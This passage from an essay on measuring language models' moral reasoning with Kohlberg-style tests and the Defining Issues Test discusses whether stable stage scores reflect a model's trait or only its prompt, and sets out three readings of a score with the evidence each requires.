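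Alpha counts it as error when a person's preferences differ from story to story in a way that other people's don't. Rerunning or reordering the same five stories doesn't measure that variation, so the standard deviations of 1 to 3 points between a chatbot's runs don't show that it is several times steadier than a person. Human retests are more comparable to a chatbot's reruns, although people remember some of their answers and may change their minds between sittings.

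The reliability figures given earlier for Kohlberg's interview concern only the scoring. They don't show whether the same person would give reasons at the same stage a month later.

### The argument that the score belongs to the prompt

A sceptic can argue that a stage score isn't a property of the model at all:

1. A property of the model should survive changes that leave the moral problem the same.
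2. Reordering the statements, paraphrasing the text and running the test again are such changes.
3. These changes can move a score from one human band to another.
4. So the score is a property of the model and the prompt together.

People's reasoning also shifts, which casts doubt on the opening premise. Elm and Weber compare Kohlberg's and Rest's tests in *Measuring Moral Judgment* (1994). They explain that Kohlberg expected a person to reason at one stage across situations, except while moving to the next, whereas Rest expected a mixture of neighbouring stages. They add that someone at Stage 4 can still judge a situation from a Stage 2 or Stage 3 perspective, and they cite research on how people's organisations and the seriousness of an issue influence their reasoning. If a manager can reason at Stage 5 about the Heinz dilemma and at Stage 3 about a colleague's expenses and still have a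 characteristic way of reasoning, then a model's score should also be able to vary and still describe the model.

Large samples of DIT answers are consistent with this. *Stages of moral judgment development* analysed 55,319 cases and found that the difficulty of the stages differed from story to story. It still interpreted the data as compatible with a single underlying dimension of moral development.

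Given these findings, scores can reasonably differ between dilemmas, because a colleague's expenses and a dying wife are different moral problems. But the findings don't justify a different score when the same 12 statements appear in a new order. The premise only needs to be loosened to require that a property stay the same under such changes to within a reasonable measurement error. People seem to meet that standard when the wording changes. Rest and colleagues estimated that DIT-1 and DIT-2 scores would correlate at .95 to .99 after correcting for the unreliability of both tests.

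The second premise holds for statement order and repeated runs. It is less secure for paraphrases of the DIT, because rewording a cryptic fragment can make it easier to understand. It fails for languages and personas, because a change of language may affect how well the model understands the test, and a persona may change whose opinion it gives. A sceptic therefore can't use GPT-4's 13-point drop in Hindi, or a model's score when it plays a ten-year-old, as an example of a change that leaves everything relevant the same.

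The third premise therefore has little direct support. In 2025, repeated runs of one prompt changed the P score by only a few points. Reordering produced a wide spread in 2023, but Tanmay and colleagues published it only as plots, and those models are outdated. No one seems to have measured the effect of paraphrasing alone. The way the P score is calculated allows large shifts from reordering, and results on other moral tasks make them plausible, but no one has shown how large they are in a current model.

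Even if single scores move a great deal, the mean over many orders may hardly move. A car's fuel consumption depends on the road, but buyers can still learn something about the car from a figure measured on a published test route. In the same sense, a P score averaged over a published set of prompts can be a property of the model. The sceptic's argument therefore works against a tester who reports the score from one prompt as the model's stage, but not against one who reports the average together with the set of prompts.

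### The argument from a steady score to a trait

The opposite argument is that if a model scores about 60 in every order, paraphrase and run, something lasting in the model must produce that score. Since the DIT measures moral reasoning, the argument continues, this must be a tendency to reason at the post-conventional level.

A steady score does imply a lasting cause, but the cause may be uninteresting. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that gets a question wrong under every prompt has zero variance on that question, and so appears more stable than it is. The study therefore also measures sensitivity on just the questions that the model answers correctly under at least one prompt. The DIT has no correct answers, but a model that chooses at random can still have a steady average close to the random baseline, and that stability is equally uninformative. Testers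 should check how far a model's score is from chance before counting stability in its favour.

A ceiling can have the same effect at the other end of the scale. When judge models place almost every written answer at Stage 5 or 6, the scores have little room to vary, however the models behave. This is less of a problem for the DIT, where P scores around 60 can rise or fall.

A steady score may also come from a learned preference for high-stage language. The DIT includes lofty but meaningless statements that give some protection against this. Under the checks introduced with the DIT-2, Rest and colleagues discard an answer sheet if those statements receive more than 10 points of ranking weight in total. The chatbots in Han and Chua's study seem to have passed easily, since each one's three average scores add up to exactly 100, which leaves no weight for meaningless statements. However, Han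 and Chua may have rescaled the scores to add up to 100, which could also explain some of the odd values in their figures. A model that avoids the meaningless statements may also still choose among the meaningful ones by their style.

The weakest step is the claim that the DIT measures moral reasoning in a model. A test can be reliable, giving consistent scores, without being valid, which means measuring what it is supposed to measure. For example, a bathroom scale that gives the same reading every morning is reliable, but it is not a valid measure of height.

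The Center for the Study of Ethical Development lists seven kinds of evidence for the DIT's validity in people:

- Scores differ between age and education groups.
- They rise when researchers follow the same people for years.
- They correlate with how well people understand moral concepts.
- They rise after moral education.
- They are linked to helpful behaviour and good professional decisions.
- They are linked to political attitudes and choices.
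- They are reliable.

Only the last of these is about stability. A model has no age or schooling, so the first two have no obvious equivalent. Researchers could test the link with behaviour, which is the most useful one for predicting what a model will do. In people, that link is significant for most measures but not all. Rest and colleagues say one review found it significant for 32 of 47 measures, while the center's page gives 37 of 47.

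Researchers haven't fully agreed about the DIT's structure in people either. Epstein reports a study of 234 people in three age groups that found no clear evidence of the expected stage order, contrary to earlier work. The analysis of 55,319 cases found a good fit to that order and deserves more weight because of its size, but it covers only people. Before comparing models with human bands, researchers would need to know whether each statement measures the same thing in both. In *Measuring Moral Reasoning using Moral Dilemmas*, Choi, Han and colleagues examined the behavioral DIT for differential item functioning, which occurs when people at the same underlying level but in different groups tend to answer an item differently. Researchers could run the same check with models and people as the two groups.

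More testing can't make up for a lack of validity. When Rest and colleagues combined the stories from the original DIT and the DIT-2, alpha rose to .90, from .81 for the DIT-2's N2 score alone. The correlation with education rose only from .69 to .73, and the correlation with views on public policy from .50 to .52. Averaging a model's score over hundreds of prompts would likewise make it more precise without showing that it predicts anything else.

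The DIT may also leave out an important part of moral reasoning, because it lists the considerations for the respondent. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, now outdated, with people who had no training in philosophy. The first test used 12 short cases from earlier studies, and 590 people judged the models' answers against the human answer that the researchers had picked as the best of several for each case. No model did significantly worse on any of five questions, such as which features of the case mattered and how much. The second test used new cases that hid the important features among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people at picking those features out.

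A DIT respondent doesn't have to find the morally relevant features of a dilemma, because the 12 statements already name them. A model could therefore rank the statements about Heinz consistently and sensibly but still overlook a dying wife mentioned in a long email about pharmacy prices.

### Three readings of a score

Given these two arguments, a score of, say, 58 can be understood in three ways. Each requires different evidence and allows a different claim. The figures in the last column are invented.

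| Reading | Evidence it requires | What a tester could report |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about one model and one prompt | Repeated runs of that prompt | "This version scored 58 on the DIT-2 in its printed order, in English, at temperature 1 (ten runs, SD 2)." |
| A distribution over prompts | Many variants from a published set, with repeated runs | "Over 12 orders and three paraphrases, it averaged 58, with a standard deviation of 5 and a range from 46 to 68." |
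| A trait of the model | The same distribution, plus evidence that the score predicts the model's reasoning or behaviour elsewhere | "It tends to give priority to post-conventional considerations, including in conversations unlike the test." |

Most people take a phrase such as "GPT-4 reasons at a post-conventional level" to describe a trait of the model. This trait reading has the least support, since no study has shown that a model's stage score predicts how it handles moral problems outside the test. A convincing study would measure the scores of many models and then count how often each prioritizes rights or fair procedures when users ask for advice on unfamiliar problems. If the trait reading is correct, models with higher scores should do so more often, even after allowing for their general ability.

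Treating the scores as a distribution requires no such evidence, and it fits Rest's view that reasoning is a mixture of stages. The distribution also shows whether a model scores about the same on every prompt or high on some and low on others, which cannot be seen from an average.

But the distribution of scores depends on the set of prompts. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three families of prompts as a sample from all the strategies that people commonly use, and a tester of moral stages would have to make a similar assumption. Orderings are easy to sample, because a computer can draw them at random. Paraphrases are harder, because nobody has a list of all the reasonable ways to reword the Heinz dilemma, and 12 similar versions will produce a narrower distribution than 12 varied ones. Publishing the full set lets readers judge whether the choice was fair.

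Most published DIT scores from a single version of the test support only the weakest interpretation, that the score describes one model given one prompt. Under this interpretation, the scores can't be used to rank models in general or to compare them with graduate students. They can still help a company check whether an update has changed its chatbot. If the company gives the old and new versions the same prompt and runs each enough times, a clear difference in score shows that something has changed, even if nobody can say which stage either version has reached.
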